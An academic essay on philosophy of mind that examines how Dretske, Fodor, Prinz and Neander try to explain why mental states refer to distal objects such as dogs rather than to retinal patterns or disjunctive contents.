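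The definition of information places no limit on how complicated a content can be, so the content of R could be this enormous disjunction even if nobody would ever describe it that way. Dretske would have to add such a limit, or show that something other than constant information favours the snake.

### What learning does not settle

Garson names Barry Loewer (1987), Daniel Dennett (1987) and Karen Neander among the philosophers who have disputed details of Dretske's solution. He thinks the solution survives. However, several difficulties remain in different parts of the argument.

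An animal can also learn unreliable signs. Suppose that a harmless snake smells the same as the rattlesnake, and that its smell reaches the rat on one in twenty of the evenings when no rattlesnake is near. R now occurs on 9 per cent of all evenings because of a rattlesnake and on 4.5 per cent because of the harmless snake. Given R, the probability of a rattlesnake is only two thirds, so R no longer carries the information that a rattlesnake is near. Yet when the harmless snake causes R, we want to say that the rat has made a mistake.

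Requiring a constant meaning does not help, because the information about the rattlesnake is not constant either. Slater concludes in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning and unchanging natural meaning fails to make misrepresentation possible. A defender would have to reply that R kept the function of indicating rattlesnakes even when it stopped indicating them reliably. That function would then explain why the harmless snake causes an error, but the argument about information would need an independent account of where the function comes from.

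Dennett doubts there is always a fact about what such functions are. He describes an American drinks machine that goes into a state Q when someone inserts a quarter. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as American quarters, so they also produce Q. If the owner of a Panamanian drinks company chooses the machine to accept quarter-balboas, Dennett would say an American quarter now fools the machine. He thinks the meaning of Q depends only on the purpose for which people selected the machine. Most of his opponents would accept this about machines, but Dennett thinks it applies to people too.

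Giving the machine a second sensor would not settle the matter. If one sensor weighed the coin and another tested the metal, and either could produce Q, there would be two routes from the coin to Q, but each sensor would respond to both coins in the same way. This difficulty is closer to the disjunction problem than to the distality problem, because the two coins are at the same point in the causal chain. Dretske's two routes could still give us a reason to say that Q is about a coin and not about either sensor's reading.

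The appeal to learning also restricts which animals can have definite distal contents. Neander gives the toad's worm-detecting state a distal content without requiring that the toad be able to learn new signs of worms, and anyone who agrees with her about the toad will find Dretske's condition too strict. If an injury left a rat unable to learn new signs but did not affect its sight, hearing or response to snakes, the list of stimuli that can produce R would be fixed from then on, and *S1 or S2* would again be a possible content. It also seems strange that R should become less clearly about snakes when the rat still detects them in the same way.

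### Garson's version

Garson prefers Dretske's solution to Schulte's but thinks that Dretske misstated it. Dretske spoke as though R had two kinds of content, a list of stimuli that changes as the rat learns and a snake content that stays the same, and then preferred the second. A critic could fairly ask why permanence should matter.

Garson replies that the changing list was never the state's content. On a theory that explains content by function, what a state means has to match what some mechanism has the function of doing. Individual kangaroo rats may learn different signs, and no mechanism that the species shares has the function of producing R in response to one particular rat's list. The shared mechanism has the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli the learning process recruits. A finite list is therefore the wrong content at every moment of the rat's life, and there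 is no need to compare one moment with another.

This version deals well with the injured rat. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a learning mechanism that no longer works can likewise keep the function evolution selected it for. The version also removes the long-disjunction problem, at least if the mechanism's function does not mention any list of stimuli.

But the phrase "whatever stimuli the learning process happens to recruit" still describes the stimuli, not the snake. A critic can propose that R means *one of the recruited stimuli is present*. Garson's argument does not exclude this content, which is proximal, involves no finite list, and stays the same as the rat learns.

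The natural reply is that evolution kept the learning mechanism because the stimuli it recruited came from snakes. A mechanism that linked R to unimportant smells would not have helped the rat's ancestors. This seems right, but it makes learning less important than it first appeared. Evolution presumably also kept the inborn link between the sight of a snake and R because the sight came from snakes. If facts about why a mechanism evolved can make R about the snake rather than the recruited stimuli, it is hard to see why they could not do so when the stimuli are fixed from birth, or when there is only one of them.

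Garson accepts that the toad's visual mechanism has the function of responding to worms and, by the same reasoning about natural selection, the function of responding to worm-shaped retinal impressions. This raises the question of which function fixes the content. On his account, the question does not arise for animals with a suitable biological mechanism for learning. It remains for animals that cannot acquire new signs, because they still have both functions.

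## Fodor's asymmetric dependence between causal laws

Jerry Fodor tried to explain content without appealing to functions, partly because he thought functions leave questions like the one about the toad unanswered. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, presents Fodor's argument using a frog that snaps at flies. The little black dots in the frog's surroundings are flies, so it eats just as many flies whether we say its visual mechanism has the function of catching flies or of catching dots. Natural selection therefore gives us no reason to prefer one description. Fodor proposed that a state's meaning depends instead on the causal laws that connect it to its causes, and on which of these laws would survive if others failed.

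Fodor also wanted to explain what he called the *robustness* of meaning. Thinking about old westerns may lead someone to think about horses when no horse is near, and the thought is still about horses. He held that explaining how a state can keep one meaning despite such varied causes is the same task as solving the disjunction problem.

### The conditions

One thing depends asymmetrically on another when the dependence does not run both ways. Riding a bicycle depends on there being a bicycle, for example, but a bicycle can exist without anyone riding it. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor used this idea to explain error: foxes cause D only because dogs do, while dogs would cause D whether or not foxes did. In "A Theory of Content" (1990), he developed it into a set of conditions. D means *dog* if:

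1. it is a law that dogs cause D;
2. anything else that actually causes D does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, so that if dogs stopped causing D, the other things would stop at once;
4. dogs have actually caused some occurrences of D.

The third condition excludes dependence that lies only in the past, as with Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean *food*. Once the dog has learned the connection, the bell would still make it salivate even if food no longer did.

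The fourth condition makes the theory mixed, because it adds a fact about history to claims about laws. It is useful in cases like Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where a different substance, XYZ, looks and tastes exactly like water. XYZ would cause our thoughts of water if we came across it, but it has never caused any, so those thoughts cannot be about XYZ. The second condition covers only actual causes, so XYZ does not prevent the thoughts from being about water.

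Fodor offered the conditions as sufficient but not necessary for content, so a state that fails them could still have content. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, deny that the conditions are sufficient.

### Dogs, foxes and the look they share

Foxes far off in bad light cause D because they look like dogs. Fodor would say that if dogs did not cause D, foxes would not either. But if a person learned to tell the two animals apart, dogs would still cause D and foxes no longer would. The law that foxes cause D therefore depends asymmetrically on the law that dogs do, so D means *dog* and going into D on seeing a fox is a mistake. Similarly, the question about Fido causes D only because dogs do.

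Fodor also has to exclude *dog or fox* as the content of D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "dogs or foxes cause D" as a law that holds only if both animals cause D. If foxes stop causing D, this law fails but the law about dogs survives. If dogs stop causing D, foxes stop too, and both laws fail. The disjunctive law therefore depends on the law about dogs, but not the reverse.

In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins objects that the asymmetry appears only if we switch between two ways of breaking a law. His example uses mice and shrews, but the same argument applies to dogs and foxes. Both animals cause a doggy look, and the look causes D. We can stop an animal from causing D by stopping it from producing the look or by stopping the look from causing D.

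Fodor claims that if the law connecting dogs to D broke, foxes would stop causing D too, but that if the law connecting foxes to D broke, dogs would go on causing it. The first claim holds only if the doggy look stops causing D, because if dogs just ceased to look doggy, foxes would still cause D. The second holds only if foxes cease to look doggy, because if the doggy look stopped causing D, dogs would stop causing it too. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against using a different rule for how each law breaks, but he doubts that a theory this contrived explains why D means *dog*.

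Possible worlds offer a more uniform test, though Fodor disliked relying on them. As Rønning presents it, one law depends asymmetrically on a second if worlds where only the second holds are closer to ours than worlds where only the first does. A world where a person has learned to tell foxes from dogs is presumably closer to ours than one where dogs have changed in appearance but foxes still look the way dogs used to. So the fox law depends asymmetrically on the dog law.

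This answers Cummins's complaint about switching, but his diagram of the causes raises a more serious problem for distality. On the reading Fodor needs, foxes' causing D depends on dogs' causing D because both animals cause it through the same look. If the look stopped causing D, neither animal would cause it, so the law connecting the look to D seems the most basic.

### Why the test that excludes fire favours the retinal pattern

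Asymmetric dependence deals well with causes that are too remote. Fodor's example is the word "smoke". Fires cause people to use the word by producing smoke. If fires stopped producing smoke, smoke would still cause people to use the word. But if smoke no longer caused people to use it, neither would fires. The word therefore means *smoke*, not *fire*. Similarly, an owner's leaving a gate open causes D only because dogs cause D, so D is not about the gate.

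However, the retinal pattern comes between the dog and D just as smoke comes between the fire and the word "smoke". Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs can cause D only by way of one retinal pattern, p. If p stopped causing D, dogs would stop too. If dogs came to look different, they would no longer cause D, but p still would. The law that dogs cause D therefore depends asymmetrically on the law that p does. By the same reasoning that excluded fire from the meaning of "smoke", D appears to mean *p* and not *dog*.

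Fodor argued in 1990 that in a causal chain of this shape, where A causes B and B causes C, it does not follow that C means *B*. Content requires robustness as well as dependence, so C must sometimes have causes other than B, and in a simple chain it never does. By the same reasoning, if every occurrence of D comes about through p, D does not mean *p*.

This reply does not show that D means *dog*. Fodor's second condition requires p to cause D only because dogs do, but p would still cause D if dogs looked different. On this reply, therefore, the theory gives D no content.

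The reply also stops working once D has other causes. The question about Fido can cause D without any doggy pattern on the retina. If the question causes D only because something more basic does, that something could be p as easily as the dog. Rønning notices the same tension in Fodor's own examples. The smoke case and the simple chain have the same structure, but Fodor says that "smoke" means the middle link and that C does not. Rønning suggests the difference is that the word "smoke" can have causes other than smoke, whereas C cannot occur without B. Like the word, ordinary thoughts about dogs can have causes other than dogs.

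### One pattern and the whole set

In reality, dogs cause D through many sights, sounds and smells. Here, *the set* means all the stimuli by which dogs can now cause D in a certain person, and p is one retinal pattern in it. The table shows what would happen to each law if something in the chain changed.

| Change | Do dogs still cause D? | Does p still cause D? | Do stimuli in the set still cause D? |
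|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs come to look, sound and smell quite different | no | yes | yes |
| p stops causing D | yes | no | yes, except p |
| Every stimulus in the set stops causing D | no | no | no |

The second row shows that dogs can cause D without p, so D does not mean *p*. But the first row shows that p's ability to cause D does not depend on dogs either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there may be no basic law on which all the others depend. Since neither the law about dogs nor the law about any one stimulus depends on the other, Fodor's conditions do not give D any content.

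The third row is a bigger problem for the claim that D means dog. If no stimulus in the set caused D, dogs could not cause it, but the first row shows that the stimuli could still cause D without dogs. So the law connecting the set to D seems to be the basic one, and D seems to mean that one of these stimuli is present. D would then be correct even when a fox produced the stimulus, so the disjunction problem would return as well.

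Whether the law about the set is basic depends on how we understand "the stimuli in the set cause D". If it means that *each* of them does, the law fails as soon as p stops causing D, although dogs still cause D by other routes. The law about dogs therefore does not depend on the law about the set, and the set is no longer a rival. The encyclopedia interprets the law about dogs or foxes in the same way. But the conditions still fail, because each stimulus would cause D without dogs.

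If the law means only that *some* of the stimuli cause D, then it is basic, and D means the set of stimuli. But if we read "dogs or foxes cause D" in the same loose way, it fails only when neither animal causes D. Since foxes would stop causing D if dogs stopped, this law fails exactly when the law about dogs fails, and Fodor loses his reason for preferring *dog* to *dog or fox*. The theory does not imply that D means *dog* on either reading.

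Comparing possible worlds gives no better result. In worlds where the stimuli still cause D but dogs do not, dogs have changed their appearance, voice and smell. In worlds where dogs cause D but none of the present stimuli do, dogs must have changed and people must also have come to respond to the new signs instead of the old ones. The second kind of world seems farther from ours.

### Fodor's reply that the set has no end

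Fodor replied in "A Theory of Content" that dogs cause D through an open-ended set of stimuli, so there is no fixed list of patterns for D to mean.

A person's beliefs affect which stimuli can make her think of a dog. A lead hanging by the door may be enough, or a paw print in the snow, or a text message from a neighbour. Fodor's example of protons in *Psychosemantics* shows this even more clearly, because nobody sees a proton and physicists detect protons by reasoning from instruments. Fodor held that a thought can mean *proton* if protons reliably cause it through some mechanism that responds to their traces, whatever the mechanism is. The trace could be a track in a photograph or a number on a screen, and new instruments will add others.

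For any list of stimuli, then, dogs could cause D through a stimulus that is not on it. The argument resembles Dretske's appeal to learning new signs, but reasoning extends the list much further than a rat's associations can. This also makes it harder to defend the rival view that D is about the stimuli, because a list of everything that could lead someone to think of a dog, given suitable beliefs, would include almost any stimulus a person can notice. Most of these stimuli hardly ever cause D, so there is no plausible law that stimuli on the list cause D.

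This is the best argument Fodor's theory offers that D is about the dog, but his third condition, that the dependence must hold at one time, weakens it. At any one time, a person's beliefs fix which stimuli would cause D in her. If all of those stimuli lost their effect at that moment, dogs would no longer cause D in her. The set of stimuli is open-ended only because her beliefs can change. Fodor could drop the third condition, but then he would need another way to deal with the bell and the food.

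Fodor could also say that the law about dogs covers thinkers in general, whose beliefs differ, so no one set of stimuli would fit them all. But according to *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight*, his theory concerns laws about an individual thinker's mental symbols.

Besides Adams and Aizawa, Louise Antony and Joseph Levine criticised Fodor's theory. Their paper appeared in *Meaning in Mind* (Loewer and Rey 1991), which also contains Fodor's replies to his critics.

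### An animal with three stimuli

The reply does not help with an animal whose set of stimuli is small and fixed. Suppose exactly three retinal patterns can cause a state E in a simple animal, and E makes it snap. Worms produce all three patterns, and the animal cannot learn new signs or reason about worms. If the three patterns stopped causing E, worms would stop causing it too. If worms changed their shape, the patterns would still cause E. The critic's list is complete for this animal and stays the same throughout its life.

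Fodor could use his reply about causal chains to say that E does not mean *one of the three patterns*, because nothing else ever causes E. But E does not mean *worm* either, since the patterns do not depend on worms. On his theory, E therefore has no content, much as Dretske found no definite content in the magnetic bacterium.

Fodor's conditions are only sufficient, so this result does not refute him. He could say that his theory is about thoughts like ours and that something else explains the perceptions of simple animals such as toads. But the same gap may exist in people, if some of our perceptual states respond only to fixed sets of stimuli and are unaffected by what we believe.

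### The charge that Fodor assumes the dependence

A state like D is presumably a pattern of brain activity, and many things could cause that activity without any dogs being involved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adams and Aizawa objected in 1994 that a well-placed microelectrode could do so. The electrode's ability to cause D doesn't depend on dogs' ability to cause it, so the electrode seems to violate Fodor's second condition. The condition covers only what "actually" causes D, which partly answers the objection, since most people have never had an electrode in their brains. But as the condition is worded, if a surgeon once caused D in a patient with an electrode, the theory would no longer give a reason to say that the patient's thoughts of dogs are about dogs, which can't be right.

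Several critics, including William Seager in 1993, have argued that Fodor's asymmetric dependence presupposes meaning. On Fodor's account, foxes can cause a certain brain event, D, only because dogs can. Explaining this by saying that D means *dog* and that we mistake the fox for a dog would be circular, because the dependence was supposed to explain why D means *dog*.

In 1987, Fodor anticipated a similar worry about circularity. He argued that he only had to state conditions for meaning without using words like "means" or "refers", and to claim that a state has its content when those conditions hold. He thought he did not have to explain the connection between mind and world. The mechanism behind that connection could involve inference, which has content, because the conditions do not mention it.

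Cummins thinks this is too easy. He compares it to defining caloric, the fluid that people once thought made things hot, as whatever increases in a pan of tap water on a lit stove. The definition avoids circularity by pointing to an example, but it does not tell us what caloric is. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* makes the related criticism that describing hypothetical cases that meet Fodor's conditions is not enough, because we also need to know whether the laws that govern actual thinkers depend on one another in this way.

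The charge is hard for Fodor to answer in the case of the distality problem. He can explain why foxes causing D depends on dogs causing D without mentioning meaning, since both animals produce the same stimuli and the stimuli cause D. But that explanation makes the law about the stimuli basic. An explanation that makes the law about dogs basic seems to require that the person take the stimuli as signs of a dog, which presupposes that D is about dogs.

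Fodor's theory also assumes that we know which states are symbols. He compares only laws with the same effect, such as the laws about what causes D. Rønning objects that this does not explain why smoke itself, as opposed to the word, fails to mean *fire*. The same question arises for the retinal pattern, which dogs cause but which most people would say does not mean *dog*. Mariano argues in *Double Disjunctivitis* that more than one symbol may be connected by law to the same property, and that Fodor's condition presupposes a solution to this further problem.

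The condition on actual history does not favour the dog over the stimuli, because whenever a dog has caused D through the senses, some stimulus has caused it too. History plays a larger part in the theory of Jesse Prinz, who, according to Artiga (2012), tried to combine Fodor's account with Dretske's.

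## Learning history and the first causes of a concept

Most people first learn to think about dogs from dogs, even if foxes, drawings and questions about Fido later bring dogs to mind. Some causal theorists therefore hold that a state is about whatever caused it while the person was acquiring it. Later causes can then produce mistakes without changing what the state is about. Dretske proposed a theory of this kind in 1981 and a different one in 1988. Prinz's 2002 theory relies on the very first cause. All three theories face the distality problem, because when a child learns from a dog she sees, a retinal pattern is present as well.

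### Dretske's learning period

In Dretske's 1981 theory, the content of a belief is the information that learning shaped the underlying brain structure to carry. He compares learning a concept to building a computer program that recognises the letter A. The program has to produce the same internal state for every printed A, whatever its size, slant or colour. A program that merely passed on everything it received would not recognise anything.

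Suppose a child, Mia, is learning to recognise dogs in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the sort of training the theory requires. A teacher shows Mia real dogs in good light and makes sure that her state D comes to respond to them and not to foxes or stuffed toys. The training ends once D has the function of responding to dogs. If a fox later sets off D, D has failed to perform that function and Mia has a false belief.

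This theory allows for error, which information alone did not. It also keeps accidental features of the examples out of the concept's meaning. If every dog Mia met happened to be brown, D would still not mean *brown dog*, provided that a black dog would have set it off just as readily. For Dretske, such a coincidence carries no information, because only lawful connections do.

The retinal pattern is no coincidence, however, because every dog that set off D during the training did so through some stimulus. D therefore also carried the information that one of these stimuli was present. Dretske remarks that the countless sensory inputs that lead to the same belief may share nothing except the information they carry. This is a reason to describe Mia's lessons in terms of dogs, but the description "one of the stimuli that set off D was present" is also true of every lesson.

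Correction might give us a reason to take Mia's inner state D to be about dogs and not about a retinal pattern. Suppose that a fox at dusk produces the same pattern on Mia's retina as a dog once did, and D occurs. Her teacher, who is standing closer, says, "No, that's a fox." The correction depends on which animal is there and not on the pattern in Mia's eye, so it supports the view that D is about dogs. But it can do this only because the teacher can already think about dogs.

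### When does learning end?

Fodor objected in *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984) that there is no principled point at which learning stops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time, and we may go on learning all our lives. Without such a point, it is unclear whether Mia's early responses to foxes are mistakes or part of the process that gives D its content.

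Dretske could accept a vague boundary, since there is also no exact moment when a child becomes an adult. But Fodor had another argument that does not depend on where the boundary is. Suppose Mia's training ends on Friday, and on Saturday she sees a fox in the fog and goes into D. We want to say that she has mistaken it for a dog. But if she had seen the same fox on Thursday, it would have set off D then too. So by Friday she had learned to respond to dogs and to some foxes, and we might as well say that D means *dog or fox*, in which case her belief on Saturday would be true.

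One reply is that only the actual lessons count, and none of them included a fox. The content of D then depends on whether a fox happened to walk past on Thursday. Another reply is that the teacher would have corrected Mia on Thursday. That is probably true, but if the correction matters because the teacher meant D to be about dogs, the theory uses the teacher's intentions to explain content. This reply also leaves out animals that learn without a teacher.

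### Recruitment by learning

According to Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988), a state first indicates something without having the function of doing so. Learning, which does not require a teacher, then gives the state control over some behaviour because of what it indicates, and so the state acquires the function of indicating it. Dretske wanted to show how a state's meaning, and not just its physical properties, could help explain what an animal does.

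Suppose D already occurs in Mia whenever a dog is close, but has no effect on her behaviour. A few times she happens to reach out while D is occurring, and a friendly dog licks her hand. She enjoys this, and soon D makes her reach. Many other states are occurring in her brain at the time, but D gains control of her arm because it occurs when there is a dog to lick her.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, observe that on Dretske's analysis even operant conditioning (learning from the results of behaviour) and classical conditioning (learning that one stimulus goes with another) involve mental representation. They find that the analysis fits the known physiology of conditioning but misses necessary features of representation in humans.

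The recruitment theory answers the distality problem better than the appeal to a learning period does, because the lick came from the dog. If the same retinal pattern had occurred without a dog, Mia would have reached out and touched nothing, and D would not have gained control of her arm. If dogs had looked different and D had detected them through some other pattern, she would have learned in the same way. An explanation of her learning therefore has to mention the dog but not that particular pattern.

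A critic can reply that D detected dogs only by responding to certain patterns, so its response to them is part of the explanation too. The critic can also replace the particular pattern with *whatever stimulus leads to a lick*, which covers the case where dogs look different. The same dispute arises over theories that explain functions by natural selection. Still, what happened after Mia reached out gives the dog an advantage over the pattern that the causes of D during learning could not, since the dog and the pattern were always present together.

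### Prinz's two conditions

In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), Jesse Prinz argues that concepts are stored copies of perceptions or combinations of such copies. He calls them *proxytypes*. Mia's concept of a dog might include how dogs look, bark and smell. But these records do not settle what the concept refers to. For that, Prinz gives two conditions, which Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, reports as follows. X is the content of a concept C if:

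1. "Xs nomologically covary with tokens of C", and
2. "An X was the incipient cause of C".

A *token* of a concept C is a single occurrence of it. Nomological, or lawful, covariation means that, other things being equal, Xs would still cause tokens of C in nearby possible worlds, where things are slightly different but the person still has the concept. The *incipient cause* of C is the thing that brought the concept into existence. Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, traces the idea of an incipient cause to Dretske's learning period and Saul Kripke's work on how names refer.

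Prinz's covariation and incipient-cause conditions are supposed to exclude different things. Viceroys and other mimics of monarch butterflies would also activate a person's concept of a monarch, so they meet the covariation condition. The incipient-cause condition excludes them because a monarch, not a mimic, first produced the concept. The same condition excludes XYZ from the content of our concept of water. Unlike Fodor, Prinz does not require a concept's other causal links to depend on its link to the right cause.

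The first sighting of a monarch also involved a retinal image, and the monarch was a butterfly and an insect as well. Prinz says that, because of covariation, his concept "refers to monarchs and monarch mimics but not to butterflies or retinal images". He calls the question of which kind the first sample represents the *qua problem*, and the distality problem the *chain problem*. So even on Prinz's own account, learning history only explains why the concept refers to the object rather than its look-alikes, and not why it refers to the object rather than the retinal image.

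### Whether covariation excludes the retinal image

Artiga denies that covariation can do this job, because the retinal images that monarchs produce would also cause the concept in nearby worlds.

Prinz could exclude a single retinal pattern. If Mia had first seen a dog from the other side, the pattern p that actually started her concept might never have occurred, but dogs would still cause D. This argument does not exclude *an image of the sort that dogs produce*, because Mia would have had such an image from either side, it would have caused D, and one was present when her concept began. If Mia first heard a dog bark behind a fence, no retinal image started her concept, but *a stimulus of the sort that dogs produce* did.

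The condition that "Xs cause tokens of C" could mean that some Xs do. Butterflies would then cause tokens of the monarch concept, because monarchs are butterflies. Artiga reads the condition this way and concludes that the concept would mean *monarch or butterfly or insect*, and so on. If the condition instead means that Xs in general cause tokens of C, it excludes butterflies, since most butterflies do not make anyone think of monarchs. Prinz presumably had something like this in mind.

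The loose reading excludes too little, but the stricter reading favours the retinal image. A clear image of a dog on Mia's retina nearly always causes D, while a dog asleep behind a hedge does not. Theories that rank candidates by how probable they make the state favour near causes for the same reason. The stricter reading also lets in kinds that are too narrow. If the first dog was a poodle and poodles reliably cause D, *poodle* meets both conditions.

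Prinz adds further tests that he calls *semantic markers*. C is a concept of a kind if Xs would still cause C had they looked different. C is a concept of an appearance, such as *monarch-looking thing*, if Xs would not have caused C had they always looked different. A third test identifies concepts of individuals. Artiga objects that monarchs, butterflies and insects are all kinds, so the tests do not distinguish between them.

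The tests also do not address the retinal image, because even an appearance like *dog-looking thing* belongs to objects in the world. Their results also depend on when we imagine dogs' appearance changing. If dogs changed their appearance tomorrow, seeing one would no longer activate Mia's concept. If they had always looked different, she would still have learned to recognise them, but with different stored perceptions, and it is not clear that she would have had the same concept.

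Artiga uses a lottery example to show that it is hard to say when two concepts are the same. John wins the lottery, cancels a trip to Morocco and goes to China, where he forms a concept of an exotic fruit. In all nearby worlds he loses, goes to Morocco and forms a concept of a different fruit. The two concepts play the same part in his thinking. If they are the same concept, the Chinese fruit fails the covariation condition, and John's actual concept is not about the fruit he saw. If they are different concepts, Prinz has to explain the difference without appealing to their contents, since content is what he is trying to explain.

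Artiga (2014) tries to improve the theory before rejecting it. In the improved version, if two candidates meet both conditions, the concept is about the one that would still cause it in nearby worlds where only one of them is present. This fails because people make mistakes in those worlds too. For example, some butterflies that are not monarchs would still make John think of monarchs.

We can test whether the inner state D is about the dog or the image on the retina by asking what happens when one occurs without the other. A dog that Mia hears but does not see causes D without the image. A lifelike drawing of a dog produces the image, and so D, without a dog. Because D occurs in both cases, the test gives no reason to choose the dog over the image.

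Artiga also discusses an earlier version, from 2000, in which Xs must cause C *in virtue of* being Xs. According to Prinz, one way to meet this requirement is that nothing else is sufficient by law to cause C on that occasion. A dog can hardly meet it this way, because the retinal pattern it produces is presumably sufficient. Another way is that the thing would not have caused C if it had not been an X. A dog seen in good light can pass this test, but so can the pattern, since a pattern without the doggy shape would not have caused D.

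Finally, Artiga suspects that the covariation condition is circular, as critics said of Fodor's theory. Trees would still cause our concept of a tree if things were slightly different, but the obvious explanation is that the concept means *tree*, which is what the condition was meant to explain.

### Learning from pictures and from a fox

Suppose Mia learns to recognise dogs from a picture book and sees a live dog only months later. Or suppose her father points to a fox at dusk and says "dog", but every later example is a real dog. The table shows what D would mean on each theory, leaving the retinal pattern aside.

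| Theory | Mia learned from pictures | The first example was a fox |
|---|---|---|
| Learning period (1981) | *picture of a dog* | *dog or fox*, unless the fox does not count |
| Recruitment (1988) | at first, *picture of a dog* | probably *dog* |
| Prinz's two conditions | *picture of a dog* or *dog-looking thing* | *fox* |

In the first case, D carries during training the information that a picture of a dog is on the page, not that a dog is in the room. The 1981 theory therefore implies that when Mia meets her first live dog, she is mistaken in thinking it is what the book showed her. Photographs help a little, because a photograph of a dog, unlike a cartoon, carries the information that a dog was once in front of the camera. Dretske could say that the learning period lasts until Mia has met real dogs, but then D seems to mean *dog or picture of a dog*.

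Recruitment gives a similar result at first. Mia points at the page, says "dog" and receives praise, so D gains control over her speech because it indicates pictures. But D can acquire a new function later, when live dogs begin to lick her hand, pages do not, and she learns to reach for dogs.

Prinz's theory is less flexible, because the first cause of a concept never changes. Artiga gives the example of someone whose butterfly concept was first caused by a puppet. On this theory, if pictures first caused D, then D is about pictures. Prinz could say that D is a concept of an appearance that dogs and pictures of dogs share. D would then apply correctly to a live dog, but also to a picture or a good toy.

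The theories differ more clearly in the fox case. During the learning period in Dretske's 1981 theory, D occurred once without a dog, so it did not carry the information that a dog was there. We cannot ignore the fox on the ground that Mia's father was mistaken, because his mistake presupposes that he already has a concept of dogs. On Dretske's later theory, recruitment takes many trials, and dogs account for almost all of them, so one fox makes little difference. On Prinz's theory, the fox fixes the content. If foxes go on causing D in nearby worlds, D means *fox*, and Mia is wrong whenever she applies it to a dog.

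Prinz considers a similar case in which an alligator causes John to form a concept that he afterwards applies only to crocodiles. One of Prinz's replies is that John at some point forms a new concept, first caused by a crocodile. Artiga asks when this happens. If it happens at the 56th crocodile, John was wrong about the 55th and right about the 56th, although nothing important changed in between. Artiga also argues, in a 2012 paper, that if a new concept forms as soon as something new sets off the old one, nobody ever applies a concept wrongly. Artiga thinks that meanings can change gradually, which a theory based on a single first cause cannot allow.

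In his other reply, Prinz accepts that the concept still refers to alligators. He compares it to a fly swatter, which remains a fly swatter even if its owner uses it only as a paperweight. Artiga answers that a fly swatter gets its purpose from its maker's intentions, which a theory of content cannot use in the same way. A fly swatter can also become a paperweight while remaining a fly swatter, whereas on Prinz's theory the concept never comes to be about crocodiles.

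Prinz could make an exception for Mia, since she is learning a word from other people. He allows that when we defer to a community about what a concept refers to, the concept may have several incipient causes, including things that other members encountered. Mia's concept might then refer to dogs because her community's concept does. But this reply would not cover a child or an animal that forms a concept alone.

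### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of an adult human, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman walks and talks like us, and when he sees a dog he goes into a state just like D, but he has never learned anything. On all three theories, that state is not about anything at first.

Covariation alone would give Swampman thoughts about dogs, because he would respond to dogs in nearby worlds just as his human counterpart would. According to Artiga, this was part of Prinz's reason for using covariation. But the incipient-cause condition rules those thoughts out. It requires a cause that created the concept, and the only candidate is the lightning, which does not go on causing D in nearby worlds.

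*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Dretske, Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Neander among the philosophers whose theories the example threatens. They deny that a creature's present structure is enough to give its states their content. The position is not absurd, since a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery if it did not come from the mint. Dretske can also say that Swampman will soon have thoughts about dogs, because he will start to learn from them. On Prinz's theory, the first dog he meets can help him have such thoughts only if the incipient cause is the first thing to set off D, whether or not it created the concept.

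Swampman also bears on the distality problem, because he has no learning history but still directs his behavior at dogs, not at retinal patterns, when he walks up to them and pats them. Anyone who is sure that he is thinking about dogs has to explain this without appealing to learning history. Denying that he is thinking about anything still leaves the problem of why, in a person who did learn from dogs, that history makes D about the dogs and not about the retinal patterns that came with them.

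## Neander's theory and the functions of sensory systems

Evolution, like learning, can give a brain state the function of indicating something. Karen Neander based her theory of perceptual content on the evolution of the sensory systems that produce perceptual states. If she is right, a young toad that has never seen a worm can already have a perception with a definite content, because of what its ancestors' visual systems did. Neander gave the full version in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). The theory covers only perceptual states that do not involve concepts, so it does not apply to thoughts about tomorrow, which tomorrow cannot cause.

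### Functions fixed by past selection

Neander held an *etiological* theory of functions, on which a body part's function depends on its history. Roughly, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and natural selection favoured animals with hearts for that reason. A sensory system can likewise have the function of producing a state in certain circumstances, and fail by producing it in others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some versions of the theory count only recent selection because of cases like penguins' flippers, which descend from limbs that evolved for flight.

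Hearts also make a thumping noise, and animals with thumping hearts survived. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, explains why the noise is not a function by distinguishing selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There was selection of thumping hearts, but they were selected for pumping, because silent hearts that pumped equally well would have served the animals just as well.

Collier uses the same distinction against Fodor, who thought that natural selection gives no reason to prefer one description of what an animal catches over another. Suppose that all the worm-shaped things in the toad's past were brown and nothing else was, so that its prey-detecting cells fired at brown things exactly as often as at worm-shaped things. Toads would have evolved the same cells if their prey had been worm-shaped and green, but would have needed different ones if it had been brown and round.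 So the cells were selected for responding to shape.

### Response functions and the toad

A *response function* is a function of responding to something by doing something, where the thing responded to causes the response. Critics such as Ruth Millikan doubted that such functions exist, because a function is normally an effect, while content on Neander's theory depends on causes. But natural selection can favour a disposition, and a disposition includes whatever triggers it. The pineal gland, for example, has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin in the dark, so a gland that secreted it only at noon would not be working properly.

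On Neander's theory, a perceptual state is about whatever the sensory system has the function of producing that state in response to. For example, if the human visual system has the function of producing a certain state in response to red things, because they are red, then that state means that something red is there.

The phrase "because they are red" matters, since a red thing has many other properties. Neander's test for which property does the causing, as Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, presents it, uses two hypothetical cases. Suppose that one event causes another and that the first event has the properties F and G. It causes the second event in virtue of being F, and not in virtue of being G, if:

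1. the second event would still have occurred if the first had been F but not G, and
2. the second event would not have occurred if the first had been G but not F.

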